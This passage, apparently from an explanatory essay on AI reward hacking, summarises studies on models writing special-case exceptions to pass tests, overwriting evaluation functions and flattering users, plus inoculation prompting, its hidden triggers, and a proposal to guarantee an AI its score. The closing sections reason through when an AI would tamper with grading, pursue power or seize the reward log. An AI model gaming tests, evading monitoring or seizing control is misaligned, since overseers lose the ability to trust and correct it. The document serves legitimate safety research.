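*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025) shows that correct grading can even make a model cheat more. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and simple programming problems. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of them wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a program with an exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

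The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding such exceptions, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this instruction, it produced hacks 28 percent of the time. The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with another model and by hand. That left 146 examples, all with honest programs. They trained the model on these examples with the instruction to pass the tests removed.

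The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and identified a test as wrong in 20 percent. In one example, it had to write a program that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected 20 when the right answer was 0, considered writing an exception to get around this, and then wrote the correct program. Training on that example rewards an honest program but also teaches the model to think about satisfying the tests without being told to.

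The same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, hacking ended up higher than after training with the instruction left in. This suggests that the effect depends on a model's initial behavior. A model that rarely thinks about tests learns to do so from the examples, while one that already hacks a lot mostly learns from their honest endings.

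Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the thinking behind an action as well as the action. Several commenters were more cautious. One pointed out that training makes the rewarded words more likely by whatever change is easiest, which may not be one that strengthens the thinking that produced them. Others asked for a version without the written reasoning, to see whether the effect disappears, and the researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. The researchers say their procedure is almost certainly not why the leading models hack today, since it depends on removing an instruction between generating the answers and training on them.

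The result is narrow, but it gives engineers a reason to care how the solar-cell AI arrives at a good design. If its reasoning is full of guesses about the bench, rewarding the design may strengthen the guessing. Engineers could reward good reasoning too, but this has the same problem as the detector of thoughts. A model that loses reward for writing about the tests may learn to keep thinking about them without writing it down.

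### Permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the reward unchanged but gives the model permission to exploit it during training. Suppose the engineers know that their simulator has errors but can't find them all. During training, they add a sentence to the AI's instructions saying that any design with a high score is acceptable, even one that nobody could build. An AI that then submits an impossibly thin layer has permission to do so. Training still strengthens the trick, but is less likely to teach the AI to ignore what the engineers want. The company leaves the sentence out when it puts the AI to work.

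MacDiarmid and colleagues tried inoculation in their 2025 study at Anthropic, and it substantially reduced the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour. Ordinary safety training afterwards worked less well, because the model still misbehaved in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training its production models.

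The same paper describes the main side effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on programs with hidden security flaws and put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. The finished models mostly behaved well on ordinary questions when the prompt had no such sentence. But a harmless instruction to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out hostile answers, which it didn't do in the original model or in one trained on secure programs.

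In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, and the inoculating sentence was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used a particular format. Of ten inoculated models, four never did so and three did so at most 1 percent of the time. When the researchers put the sentence back, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. The models also gave the name at substantial rates when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculating sentence worked much better, and only close copies of it triggered the behaviour, so the wording seems to matter a great deal.

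This is awkward for the solar-cell company because if an engineer later adds "never submit a design that nobody could build", the AI might associate that instruction with the earlier sentence that permitted such designs.

Reinforcement learning may suffer less from this than these experiments suggest, because it trains a model on its own attempts, while most of the experiments used text the model hadn't written. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the exact inoculating sentence produced bad behaviour in about 12 percent of answers, compared with about 22 percent when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite sentences no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem too, but didn't remove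 it.

Later work has looked at what makes a prompt trigger the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculating sentence produced. This similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similar wording does, so engineers who search only for similar sentences could miss some triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and marks the permitted setting with an invented word. Every prompt containing the word raised misbehaviour, and prompts that negated it often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, in which engineers put the inoculating sentence back and train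 the model to answer as it would have without it.

Hidden triggers can also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the flawed programs with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the flawed programs made up 90 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave bad answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for the answer in a template that looked like code, the rate was 25 percent. A company that does nothing special about a few bad examples in its training data may therefore have the same problem without knowing it, so inoculation still looks worthwhile, provided the company doesn't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that the behaviour has gone.

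Inoculation works less well for stopping the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for reward hacking, reports that it gave modest protection, reduced performance somewhat and produced results that varied a lot between runs. This isn't surprising, since the method was meant to limit what a model learns from an exploit, and the exploit is still rewarded.

A related method does aim at the exploit. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the model answers under instructions that discourage cheating, and the researchers then train it as if the instructions had allowed cheating. This kept models from learning to write special exceptions for wrong tests, overwrite the function that evaluated them, or flatter users. The method reverses the experiment with the honest programs, where the model worked under encouragement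 to cheat but was trained as if nobody had encouraged it, and so came to think about cheating unprompted. With recontextualization, the model learns to act as though cheating were discouraged, even when it is allowed.

Neither method changes a model whose goal is simply a high score. Such a model would treat the permission as information about the grader, use the exploit, and look for another when the permission ended.

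### Giving the AI the reward it wants

If an AI ends up wanting reward, the company could let it have some, since recording a high score takes almost no effort. An AI that wants a high number in the log is dangerous mainly because the engineers have arranged things so that cheating is sometimes the best way to get one. Hunger is similar in people. Most hungry people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger rarely leads people with enough food to steal, even though it isn't a moral motive.

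The company could promise the AI a score of 0.9 for every task, as long as the engineers don't catch it undermining them, and up to 0.1 more for good work. In the earlier example, tampering was worthwhile because it raised the chance of a pass from 0.7 to 0.95 and the engineers caught it only 10 percent of the time. With the promise, the AI has more to lose than to gain by tampering, because the expected score is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.97, for honest work and 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 0.90, for tampering.

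| Chance that honest work passes | Detection rate needed without the promise | Detection rate needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 26% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7.5% |

The benefit is greatest for hard tasks, where monitoring alone worked least well. An AI that had less need to worry about its score might also give more weight to its other motives, such as an interest in the cell. That would be especially valuable for work that the engineers can't easily check.

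These rewards have to stay separate from the signal that trains the AI. If that signal were 0.9 for nearly everything, the AI would learn little from it, and training would strengthen careless work almost as much as good work. An entry in the log is enough for an AI that cares only about the number. If the AI wants an actual training update, the company could compute one and never use the result, though this would take some extra computing.

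The promise also weakens the incentive to work. Suppose extra care raises the chance of a pass from 0.5 to 0.7, and the AI would give up 0.05 of score to avoid the effort. Without the promise, extra care raises its expected score by 0.2, so the effort is worthwhile. With the promise, the gain is only 0.02, which isn't enough unless the AI also wants to do the task. The company could test for this on easy tasks and retrain the AI to work harder, but the retraining might make it care more about the bonus and less about the reward it already has.

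The engineers also have to know what the AI wants. They could offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on a larger one, and raise the guaranteed payment until it stops gambling. But an AI that expects them to disapprove of its wishes may hide them, and one that suspects a test may choose whatever looks best to them. Some wishes are also too hard to grant. An AI that wants a good score for today's design is easy to satisfy, but the influence-seekers Redwood Research describes are not, because the company can't promise to use every version it trains.

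The worst case is an AI that has a larger ambition besides its easily satisfied wish for reward. Suppose it mostly wants reward but also slightly wants lasting power. While it has to earn its reward, doing so takes up most of its attention. Once the reward is guaranteed, the wish for power may decide how it uses the rest of its effort. It could still lose its reward if the engineers caught it, so it would be more careful than an AI that wanted only power, but that might just make it harder to catch.

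Even an AI whose wishes are easy to satisfy stays satisfied only while it trusts the company. If it is 97 percent sure that the company will keep satisfying them, and it values nothing else, it has a reason to seize the log once it thinks its chance of success is above 97 percent. The engineers can raise its trust by keeping their promises, including those they make during experiments. They have much less control over its estimate of its chance of success, which rises as it becomes more capable.
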